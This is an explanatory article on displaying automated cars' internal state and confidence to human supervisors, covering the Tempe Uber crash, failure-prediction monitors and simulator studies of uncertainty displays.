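# Showing human supervisors an automated car's internal state so they can anticipate its mistakes

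## Why the people who supervise automated cars miss their mistakes

An automated car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Most still need a supervisor, a person who watches the driving and corrects it when the software makes a mistake. The supervisor sees the road and feels the car move, but usually learns little about what the software has detected or what it will do next. Since at least 2013, researchers have tested whether internal state information (anything from inside the driving system that the car shows its supervisor) helps people anticipate mistakes.

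In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) describes a test car from the robotaxi developer Motional that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The person at the wheel assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. An experimental display indicated that the planning software was reacting to a stopped vehicle that was not there. The two causes look the same from the driver's seat, so someone who blames the cone will expect trouble at the next cone and be unprepared for it on an empty stretch of road.

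### Who has to watch, and when

The usual terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Most research on supervision concerns Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2 the car both steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator, calls the driver "fully responsible" for driving at this level. Drivers "must constantly supervise", even with their feet off the pedals, according to an SAE chart distributed by PAVE (2026), an education campaign. A Level 2 driver cannot assume that nothing is wrong just because the car has given no warning.

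At Level 3, the system does all of the driving, within limits, and the driver may do other things until the car issues a takeover request, which asks them to resume control. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature that drives at low speed in dense traffic on a divided highway. When the traffic clears, the feature reaches the limit of the conditions it was designed for. Level 3 therefore shifts part of the job of noticing when the driver is needed onto the car, which has to detect its own limits early enough for the driver to look up and take over.

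Safety drivers are trained employees who sit at the wheel of a test vehicle and take over when it errs. The software they supervise may be intended to drive without a human eventually, but during testing their role resembles a Level 2 driver's. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the job in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash of an Uber test car. According to the report, Uber gave its operators three weeks of training and further classes later. It told them to monitor both the road and the system, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and log unusual events on a tablet.

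Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. This rule made the work harder because drivers had to tell a dangerous error from a harmless one by the car's outward behaviour, while the error was still developing. An ordinary Level 2 driver has to make much the same judgement without training in how the system fails.

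### The ironies of automation

Psychologists understood the weakness of having people supervise automation long before cars were automated. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She objected that designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including watching for failures.

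People are bad at supervising automation. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That figure may not hold for driving, because a road gives a person more to watch than a dial does. But the supervisor's job is to catch the automation's failures, and a driver can see almost none of those even when there is plenty to look at on the road.

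Supervisors also miss an automated car's mistakes because those mistakes are rare. The NTSB, reviewing research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring, concluded that people detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail. Researchers call this automation complacency, meaning that people pay too little attention to an automated system, typically because it has worked well so far. The agency had already found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. Supervisors have some reason for their trust, since weeks of faultless driving are real evidence that the car is good at ordinary driving, but this is poor evidence of how it will handle a situation it has never met.

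When a rare failure does occur, the supervisor is poorly prepared to handle it. Bainbridge observed that an operator who is actively controlling a process keeps a current picture of it in mind, made up of predictions and decisions already worked out, which she called "working storage". This picture takes time to build, and plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on minimal information. Manual skill also decays with disuse, and a process that needs rescuing probably requires more skill than usual.

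Her paper also contains an objection to helping supervisors with displays. If the chance of failure is very low, she argued, the operator will not watch the screen. And if the computer can work out what the correct values should be, it ought to do the monitoring itself and sound an alarm. She thought that if a human had to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer would have to make them by methods and at a speed the human could follow, even where a less intelligible method would perform better. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, as many driving emergencies do, she wanted a reliable automatic response without human involvement.

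Human variability can cause mistakes, but it is also useful. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the habit of treating it as a liability to eliminate or control, and argues that few of the standard remedies would work without it. Companies put safety drivers in test cars because people can improvise in situations the software can't handle, but a driver can do this only while paying attention.

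### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at roughly 44 mph. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

The safety driver was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB reviewed footage from the camera facing her and found that she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where the phone lay. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

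The NTSB named the Uber operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and listed Uber's failure to guard against that complacency among the contributing causes. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had cameras trained on its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also removed the second employee from each car, who had noted information about the system while the first watched the road.

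On the same trip, a little over 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the same operator had control of the car 3 seconds later. She could respond when the system alerted her to a failure, but the fatal failure was silent for most of its course, meaning that the system kept driving on a wrong picture of the situation and gave no warning.

### What the car could have shown

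Engineers commonly divide a driving system into four parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a set of objects with positions, speeds and classes such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning, done by the motion planner, chooses the car's path and speed. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In recent designs, a single neural network may perform several of these steps. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) describes planners that take in sensor data, summarize the surroundings and output a trajectory. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) aimed to make such a planner easier for people to understand.

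Uber's system kept the steps apart, which is why investigators could reconstruct what it had computed about the pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary; outside the car's path |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
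| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere but at a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to hold back the brakes for one second, because Uber worried about violent braking for false alarms. The operator's alert sounded only after that second, 0.2 seconds before impact.

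The tablet beside the wheel showed her the route and the car's movement, but none of the information in the table. A different screen could have shown her internal state information from any of the four parts, and this information falls into four kinds.

Confidence is the most compressed of these internal states. An uncertainty display shows how sure the system is that it can handle the present situation, perhaps as a bar or a colour. In Tempe, the system's changing classification was a symptom of low confidence, but it would have helped a supervisor only if it had been turned into a number or a warning. The NTSB notes that the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a display tied only to hardware faults would have shown no warning. A confidence reading can prompt a supervisor to look harder, but it doesn't identify what to look at.

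A display of the car's internal state would show what the car has detected and what it expects to happen next. If an attentive operator had seen a person walking across the road while the screen showed a bicycle travelling along the next lane, she could have acted on the contradiction, but she would have needed to look at both the road and the screen to notice it.

The planner determines what the car will do next. For most of those 5.6 seconds, the plan contained no manoeuvre to avoid the pedestrian. A supervisor who can see the planned path can anticipate the mistake from the missing manoeuvre, without diagnosing any error in perception.

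The reason for a manoeuvre is the hardest thing to infer from outside, as the cone example showed. In Tempe, the car began to slow very slightly shortly before impact because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. A person who noticed this might well have thought the car had detected the pedestrian. Stating the reason would prevent that mistake, provided the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the decision rather than giving a plausible account made up afterwards.

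### Four outcomes that experiments measure

Two terms from psychology help to sort the results. A mental model is a person's set of beliefs about how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Situation awareness is perceiving what matters around the car, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. The driver at the traffic cone had seen the cone but had a wrong mental model of the car. The operator in Tempe lacked situation awareness for five of the last six seconds, regardless of what she believed about the software.

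An experiment on a display can measure:

- understanding, by asking people what the car is doing or why;
- trust, by asking how far they would rely on it, or by recording how often they check the road;
- correct prediction, by stopping a drive or a video and asking what the car will do next;
- timely intervention, by letting the car err and recording whether people brake or steer soon enough.

Understanding, trust and prediction do not always improve together. Better understanding can lower trust, and sometimes should, because a driver who learns that the planner reacts to vehicles that do not exist has good reason to rely on it less. More trust is an improvement only if the car deserves it. Otherwise it adds to the complacency that researchers after Bainbridge documented. Understanding also does not guarantee prediction, since a driver can know that a car sometimes brakes for a phantom vehicle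 without knowing where it will do so.

The widest gap is probably between predicting a mistake and intervening to stop it. A participant who is asked for a prediction in an experiment is already paying attention and knows that something may be about to happen. On the road, a supervisor has to be looking without being prompted, recognise the error, judge it dangerous and act before it is too late. Lack of knowledge does not explain the operator's failure to intervene in time in Tempe, because the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors, and Uber's training had covered jaywalking pedestrians. A driver can also intervene successfully without being able to predict the software's mistake, for example by braking for someone in the road with no idea how the software had interpreted the scene.

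A display can improve one outcome while worsening another, because reading it takes the supervisor's eyes off the road. The NTSB raised this concern about having a single operator handle Uber's tablet. A fair test of intervention must measure this distraction. It must also count needless takeovers, because a person who grabs the wheel at every doubtful moment will catch the real errors too.

Supervisors also need enough lead time, the interval between the first usable sign of a mistake and the last moment at which they can prevent harm. Based on the NTSB's braking figures, an attentive driver in Tempe had to be braking fully by about 2 seconds before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. At that moment the software still classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, clear of the car's path. A warning early enough to help would have had to come while the system predicted that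 the car had nothing to avoid.

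## How a car can estimate that it is about to fail

A car on the road has no correct answer to check its decisions against, so it has to estimate from indirect evidence whether it is about to fail. The system may have performed poorly on this type of road before, two models may disagree about where to steer, or the scene may look unlike the training data. Some of these signs give half a minute of warning and others about a second, and they don't all predict the same kind of failure.

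### Forecasting where the automation will stop working

MEDIATOR, a four-year European research project that began in 2019, aimed to build a system that decides from moment to moment whether the driver or the automation is fitter to drive. The system must therefore estimate the automation's fitness. In *Mediating between human driver and automation*, Christoph, Cleij and colleagues (2019) wanted that estimate to cover the present and the next few seconds to minutes, and to include a measure of reliability and the reasons for any loss of performance.

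De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024) describe the project's estimator in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*. They installed it in a prototype based on a Volvo XC90 and treated the car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, as a black box. They collected 20 hours of driving data on a Swedish route of about 60 km, noted when Pilot Assist was and wasn't available, and looked for road conditions associated with it being unavailable.

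Most of the estimator's inputs describe the road: its class, curvature and lane markings, and any intersections, roundabouts or roadworks. The researchers linked this information to each 10-metre segment of the route. They also included weather, traffic and an internal metric, which was whether the automation had detected the lane accurately enough to be available. Each condition has a coefficient x between 0 (automation is impossible) and 1 (no effect), which they set partly from the data and partly by engineering judgement. The estimator multiplies the coefficients together:

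score = 5 × x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

A straight rural road in dry weather with clear markings scores 5. Light rain multiplies the score by 0.83, lowering it to 4.15, and heavy rain multiplies it by 0.75, lowering it to 3.75. A sharp bend halves the score, and a roundabout reduces it to zero. The researchers defined three thresholds for calling the automation available: 4.95 (conservative), 3.76 (pragmatic) and 1.99 (optimistic). Under the pragmatic threshold, the automation is therefore available on this road in light rain but narrowly unavailable in heavy rain.

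The software makes a forecast by finding the next place on the planned route where availability changes and using the expected speed to convert the distance into time. If a roundabout lies 2 km ahead and the car is travelling at 80 km/h, the driver has about 90 seconds. The prototype displayed this "time budget" on its centre screen and as a shrinking bar of lights. The estimator also identifies the condition with the lowest coefficient as the main reason for the loss of automation.

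De Campos and colleagues first checked the estimator on 16 hours of driving on a different route. When it predicted that automation would be unavailable, it was right 98.8% of the time, and it predicted 97.5% of the cases in which automation was unavailable. Its F1 scores, which combine these two measures, were 0.994 for available automation and 0.981 for unavailable automation. But the researchers had repeatedly corrected errors in the route data. They warned that this might explain the results, and did not claim that the estimator would do as well on roads they had not prepared. They had no live weather or traffic data in the car, so they tested those inputs only in simulation.

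Seven test drivers then drove the second route for a total of 70 hours. The time budgets were wrong by up to about a minute, but mostly by less than 20 seconds, and the software updated them as the car got closer. Drivers typically switched the automation off 20 to 25 seconds before it would have become unavailable, soon after the car's first notice at 30 seconds. This left a comfortable margin, but all seven drivers worked for companies involved in the prototype and had been told to test it.

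The more serious limitation is that the researchers judged the forecasts by whether Pilot Assist was available, and a system can be available while it is making a dangerous mistake. Uber's software was available throughout the approach to the pedestrian in Tempe. A car that misread a pedestrian on a straight, dry, well-marked rural road would still score 5 out of 5. The MEDIATOR estimator is useful for warning a driver that the road will soon be unsuitable for automation, but it was not built to detect silent failures.

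### Disagreement between two models

One way to look for mistakes directly is to have a second system do the same job and watch for disagreement. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, tried this with the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. They trained a separate neural network to steer, using 420 hours of automated driving by 16 Teslas, and installed it in a car alongside Autopilot. When the two steering angles differed by more than a threshold, a display notified the driver.

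This method needs no access to the first system's internals. On recorded drives, disagreement predicted 90.4% of the disengagements (moments when Autopilot handed back control or the driver took it) that human annotators had labelled as challenging. A lower threshold for disagreement catches more errors but requires the driver to check more often. Disagreement does not show which of the two systems is wrong, so the driver still has to judge the road.

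### Training a monitor on past errors

Researchers can also train a second model to predict when the driving model will fail. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool did this in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), using about 150,000 driving sequences recorded in Switzerland. Their driving model predicted the speed and steering angle a human driver would choose. They called a scene "hazardous" if either prediction would differ from the human's choice by more than a set amount at any point in the next two seconds. They then trained the second model to recognise hazardous scenes from the video, speed and steering.

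They trained the two models on separate thirds of the data and tested both on the remaining third. The separation matters because a driving model makes unusually few errors on the examples it learned from, so a monitor trained on those examples would underestimate how often the car fails. Their definition of failure is debatable, because two good drivers may take the same bend at different speeds, and a model that differs from one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

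More recent monitors learn from crashes and read the driving model's internal activity. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a probe, a small model that reads information out of a larger network without changing it. They attached it to three driving models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, and ran them in a simulator. The probe learned to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route.

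These driving models hold separate sets of numbers for other road users, for the car's own state and plan, and for the road layout. The probe gives each element, such as one pedestrian, a risk score ℓ, and then combines the scores of all N elements:

combined score = τ × log[(1/N) × Σ exp(ℓ/τ)]

The setting τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1. Suppose 49 elements score 0 and one scores 8. The ordinary average is 0.16, which would hide the danger, but the formula gives about 4.1. Because the formula divides by N, a crowded street does not score higher just because it is crowded.

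The usual measure of such a monitor is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary moment. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe scored 0.833 to 0.868 on the three driving models. The best of three comparison monitors, which looked for abrupt changes in the car's recent plans and controls, scored 0.715 to 0.810.

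With its threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of ordinary frames, the probe flagged about 50% of failures on DriveTransformer and 71 to 73% on the others. The mean warning was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds with misses counted as zero, or roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the failures it caught. The test counted at most two seconds of any warning. When Liang and colleagues raised that limit to three, the mean for caught failures rose to roughly 1.8 to 2.4 seconds. Warnings tended to be shorter on routes where the car hit a vehicle or pedestrian than where it hit a fixed object or broke a rule.

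The researchers chose that threshold using the test routes, which inflates the probe's measured accuracy. When they fixed the thresholds in advance and tested the probe on new routes, it raised false alarms on 2.7 to 6.4% of ordinary frames and caught 50 to 72% of failures. A 5% rate means three minutes of false warnings in every hour of uneventful driving. Many of the probe's warnings would leave less than two seconds, the time the car in Tempe needed to stop under full braking, so they may be better suited to triggering the automatic response Bainbridge wanted than to prompting a human one.

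### Whether the monitor needs to see inside

A high score from a probe does not prove that the inside of the network holds information unavailable elsewhere. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors on VAD using recorded drives. One monitor read 512 numbers from inside the planner, while another read only 24 numbers describing the car's state, the driving command (such as an instruction to turn) and the planned path.

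The researchers first defined failure as planning a path that averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's. The internal monitor reached an AUROC of 0.868 and the simpler one 0.924. Adding the internal numbers to the simpler monitor's inputs lowered its score to 0.917, but the researchers could not distinguish this difference from chance. These results might seem circular because the definition of failure used the planned path, so the researchers also tried labels that depended on information the simpler monitor did not have. The internal monitor scored 0.780 and the simpler one 0.818 at predicting planned paths that touched the road boundary. Both scored only about 0.70 at predicting paths that passed within a metre of another road user, which is discouraging because such errors can kill people.

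They also found that a high score can be misleading. Monitors scored about 0.91 to 0.92 at predicting whether the planner would end up pointing in the wrong direction, but a monitor given only the driving command scored 0.795. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well by recognising turns. Within sharp turns, all the monitors performed close to chance. A supervisor shown these warnings would see one at most corners but learn little about which corners the car would get wrong.

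Despite these results, internal state information can still be useful to a supervisor, because the planned path is internal and a person in the driver's seat cannot normally see it. The audit suggests that, at least for the networks tested, a warning system may get most of the information it needs from the plan and the car's motion, without reading the deeper layers.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

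All of these trained monitors need examples of failure, and good driving systems produce few. *DRARL* (2025), which is about improving a driving model after disengagements, notes that disengagements are usually too rare to form a large dataset. Its method looks for a period of behaviour that the model had rarely encountered before and treats it as the reason for the disengagement. The same idea can be used to warn supervisors, since the model may be about to fail when the current scene is unlike its training data.

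Advani and colleagues tested this by fitting a statistical model to the network's internal activity during training and scoring new scenes by how improbable they were under that model. For VAD's planning failures, the AUROC was 0.500 using the camera features and 0.526 using the network's overhead view of the scene, which is close to guessing. The planner often failed in scenes that looked ordinary. The method did better at detecting inaccurate maps from LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images, with an AUROC of 0.636 to 0.729. Unfamiliarity may therefore be a better sign of bad perception than of bad planning, though two networks are thin evidence.

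### What driving models represent before a collision

Researchers have also used probes to study how a wrong prediction leads to a bad plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) examined three models in simulation. One had learned to copy human driving, one had learned by trial and error, and the third, SMART, predicts the movements of several vehicles at once. The researchers trained probes to read each model's predicted positions from its internal activity, both for the surrounding vehicles one to four seconds ahead and for the car itself. The probes sorted these positions into an 8 × 8 grid around the car, with cells 12.5 metres wide in the collision analysis.

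The researchers compared the signal before collisions with its average over whole drives. In the copying model, the signal for the nearby vehicle stayed weak and diffuse until the last ten steps (one second) before a collision, when it became concentrated close to the car. If the model had anticipated the danger, the signal should have strengthened several seconds ahead. The trial-and-error model showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that the evidence is sparse. More training data helped the models ignore distant vehicles but did not help them pick out the nearby ones that were getting closer.

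Jeon and colleagues then altered the network's internal activity to see whether the car's plan would change accordingly. They took the direction in that activity that corresponded to a particular future position, added it to the representation of another vehicle, and read out the plan again. In some cases they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

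Across both types of test, the plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the copying model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for SMART. Correcting a wrong prediction restored a more suitable plan in 8 of 16, 5 of 5 and 7 of 13 cases respectively. This is good evidence that the models use their predictions when they plan, since changing a prediction often changed the plan. It does not show that corrected predictions prevent crashes. The researchers tested only 34 corrections, of which 20 worked, and they measured the plan that a probe read out without letting the car drive on to see what happened.

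If the activity in one part of a model doesn't single out the dangerous vehicle until the last second, a monitor can't find an earlier warning there. Other parts may contain earlier evidence. When Liang and colleagues removed the numbers describing the car's own state and plan from their DriveTransformer probe and retrained it, the share of failures it caught fell from 50% to 31%, the largest drop from removing any single source. The car's plan may start to look bad before the model has represented the vehicle the car is going to hit.

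### Why most alarms would be false

Because serious failures are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a car fails in 1 of every 10,000 ten-second windows, or about once in 28 hours of driving. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other windows.

In 10,000 windows, the monitor raises on average 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 112 is real. An hour contains 360 windows, which gives about 3.6 false alarms an hour. A tenth of the failures still go unflagged. The designer can change the threshold, but this only exchanges one error for the other, as these equally invented settings show:

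| Threshold for an alarm | Failures caught | False alarm rate per window | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are real | One missed failure every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 18 | 1 in 506 | 2,800 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 3.6 | 1 in 112 | 280 hours |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 0.36 | 1 in 15 | 93 hours |

With the high threshold, the driver hears a false alarm about once every three hours, but the monitor misses three times as many failures as it does with the middle threshold. With the low threshold, it misses very few, but a driver who hears 18 false alarms an hour will probably stop paying attention to them. To make half of the alarms real while still catching 90% of failures, the monitor would have to raise a false alarm in only about 1 of 11,000 ordinary ten-second windows. The simulated monitors described above fall far short of this, though their rates are per frame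 and so not directly comparable.

### Calibrated confidence

A display could show the confidence itself, which avoids the need to choose a threshold. Supervisors can take that number at face value only if it is calibrated, meaning that the car correctly handles 90% of the situations it rates as 90% safe. A good AUROC does not guarantee calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but situations once rated 90% safe would be rated 45% safe.

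The MEDIATOR score of 0 to 5 is not a probability, and the probe's output should not be read as one either, although it lies between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues gave failure frames extra weight in training to offset their rarity, which tends to push the probe's scores above the true frequency of failure. In one simulated drive, the probe's score reached 0.97 before the car hit a guardrail, but this doesn't mean that 97% of situations with that score end in a crash.

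A useful display also has to separate dangerous moments from safe ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. In the invented example, a display that permanently read "99.99% safe" would be perfectly calibrated, because the car fails in exactly 1 window in 10,000, but it would never warn anyone. Testing whether a display can make this distinction on the road takes a long time. At that failure rate, 70 hours of driving would contain two or three failures, and collecting a hundred would take nearly 2,800 hours. How drivers respond to a displayed confidence level is a separate question, which simulator experiments have tested.

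### How a car can be confidently wrong

The fault that causes a mistake can also corrupt the estimate of whether a mistake is coming. Suppose that a car's software mistakes a line of fresh tar for a lane marking and steers along it. An estimator that checks whether lane markings are visible would count the tar as one. Its confidence would stay high because the steering and the estimate depend on the same misreading. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that checked the planned path against the software's mistaken prediction would have classed the path as clear.

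A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Fridman and colleagues measured how often two networks made the same mistake on a simpler task, labelling the 50,000 photographs in a standard test set. The main network mislabelled 25.2% of them. The networks disagreed on 23.3% of the photographs, and the researchers assumed that a person would label all of these correctly. That reduced the error rate to 10.7%, the share of photographs to which both networks gave the same wrong label. Disagreement therefore exposed slightly more than half of the main network's errors but could not distinguish the rest from its correct labels.

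Monitors trained on past errors can have the same weakness. The failure predictor that Hecker and colleagues built used the same front camera as their driving model, so low sun shining into the lens could blind both at once. Tesla's visibility monitor, which a later section examines, has a similar problem judging whether the cameras can see well enough. Probes that read a driving model's internal activity depend even more closely on that model. If the model has not registered a pedestrian, the probe has no representation of that pedestrian to assess.

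Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor a different sensor, separate training data or information from outside the car. The MEDIATOR estimator did this to some extent by using stored road data, which included a roundabout whether or not the camera had seen it. But stored data cannot include a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road. The supervisor can see that pedestrian directly, but if the car has missed the pedestrian, a confidence reading based on the car's perception would still be high.

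## Early simulator tests of a displayed confidence level

Researchers were testing confidence displays in driving simulators by 2013. In a simulator, the experimenter decides when the automation will fail and can set the display to warn of it. Researchers can therefore study whether drivers notice the reading, understand it and drive better because of it, separately from how well a car can estimate its own confidence. But a scripted reading is probably much more accurate than one a real car could produce.

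Several of these experiments measured time to collision, which is the time two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their present speed and course. A car 40 metres from a stopped vehicle and approaching at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Researchers often record the lowest value a driver reaches during a takeover, where a higher minimum is safer.

### A confused face

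Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, compared drivers who saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain with drivers who never saw one. *Feeling Uncertain* (2020) describes the symbol as a confused face reaching out with open palms. Every participant experienced both high and low automation reliability. They did other tasks during the drive but had to cooperate with the automation to drive safely.

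When the automation failed, drivers who saw the symbol had a longer time to collision. They also seemed to have better situation awareness and to know more about the system's fallibility. A later summary in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) describes the takeovers as safer but says minimum times to collision were "significantly lower" with the symbol. These statements conflict, and the original study reports an increase. "Lower" is almost certainly a slip, because the same research group described the result correctly in a paper the following year.

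The drivers who saw the face also trusted the automation more, even though they knew more about its weaknesses. This makes sense if they expected the car to show the face whenever its confidence was low, because they could then rely on the car the rest of the time. But this trust is only justified if the face appears before most failures. An overall trust rating also doesn't measure whether drivers trusted the car at the right moments.

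### Seven bars in the snow

The face in Beller's display was either on or off, so it could not show whether the car's doubt was slight or serious. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a finer scale with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a continuously updated display of the car's ability to drive in those conditions, and the other group did not. The display had seven bars that filled as confidence rose, like the signal bars on a mobile phone.

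In *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) reviews the experiment and notes that the drivers with the bars took control faster when they needed to but also spent more time looking away from the road. Helldin and colleagues found that these drivers trusted the car less than the control group did, and interpreted this as better calibrated trust.

The people who trusted the car less also watched the road less, and they may have been relying on the bars to know when to look up. This is a sensible way to divide attention at Level 3, but *Feeling Uncertain* classes Helldin's simulated system as Level 2, where drivers are supposed to keep watching, so the extra time looking away is a drawback. It would matter most if the car failed while the bars were full. Drivers with the display might then be in a worse position than drivers without it, even if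 they took over faster on average.

A driver who takes over quickly may still do it badly, for example by swerving into the next lane without checking it. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, found that showing operators how well a system is performing can improve their own performance and help them calibrate their trust in it, but may also increase their workload and slow their decisions.

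### A heartbeat that sped up in fog

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues at Loughborough University in Britain measured more of these outcomes together in *Automation Transparency* (2019). Their display was an animated heartbeat in the instrument cluster with a number beside it. They expected people to understand a racing heart as a sign of stress without having to learn a scale.

The heart rate depended entirely on how far one could see through simulated fog:

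heart rate = 50 + 90 × (1,006 − visibility in metres) / 914

The heart beat 50 times a minute when visibility was 1,006 metres and 140 times a minute when it was 91 metres. Two intermediate levels of fog gave rates of 80 and 110. The screen also turned red for half a second whenever the rate increased.

The 34 participants sat in a mock-up Land Rover cockpit and searched for target shapes on a tablet fixed to the centre console while the car drove at 70 mph on a motorway for 20 minutes. After 40 seconds of dense fog, the car issued a takeover request because a stopped vehicle lay 7 seconds ahead. Another car was overtaking on the right, so the driver had to notice both vehicles to avoid a crash. The drive included only this one failure because the researchers wanted to avoid the unrealistically frequent failures of earlier experiments.

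| Average during the takeover | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest time to collision | 2.77 seconds | 1.64 seconds |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time from the request to the driver's first action | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. The heartbeat therefore seems to have improved what drivers did during the takeover more than how quickly they started it. At 70 mph, the stopped vehicle was about 220 metres away when the request came, and visibility was 91 metres. If the simulated fog hid the vehicle completely, the average driver in both groups acted before it came into view. A driver who had already been watching the road would have had a better idea of whether the next lane was free.

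The eye-tracking data support this explanation. When the fog thickened, drivers with the heartbeat increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by 22 percentage points, while the control group's attention did not change significantly. Midway through the drive, the researchers also froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked drivers what was happening around the car. The heartbeat group answered more questions correctly (p = 0.037), but this result is weaker than it looks because the test treated each person's answers as independent.

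Every few minutes, the experimenter also asked drivers to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely. Only drivers shown the heartbeat trusted the car less as the fog thickened. Anyone who looked up could see the fog, so the display added little information about the weather. The control group apparently did not look up enough, or did not connect fog with a greater risk of failure. Some of the benefit may have come from learning that connection, in which case a short explanation before the drive might have achieved part of it.

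All the participants had practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, and knew the automation could fail. They drove through the fog conditions in the same order, with the most critical at or near the end. These choices make the two groups comparable, but the results don't show how an unprepared driver would respond after months of uneventful commuting.

### Why checking the display took effort

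The heartbeat group rated the drive as requiring more effort than the control group did, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other workload questions. In interviews, participants particularly disliked having to keep checking the display. The red flash was brief and appeared in the instrument cluster, so someone looking at the tablet could easily miss it. Before the takeover request, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat instead of the road or the tablet. They also completed fewer searches than the control group, even in clear weather, when the heart beat slowest.

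Bainbridge predicted that people would have little reason to keep watching a screen when failures are rare. Kunze and colleagues likewise doubted that drivers would keep watching the display over a longer period, especially if the car performed well. They cited earlier work in which people missed changes on a visual uncertainty display after monitoring it for a long time.

Kunze's thesis describes an experiment by Large, Burnett and colleagues in which people made a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days. One group had a display that showed the status of each sensor in green, amber or red. When an emergency takeover came on the fourth day, that group was ready sooner, meaning they had looked at the road and put at least one hand on the wheel. This is some evidence that the display was still useful after three days, although being ready to drive is only the first step in a safe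 takeover.

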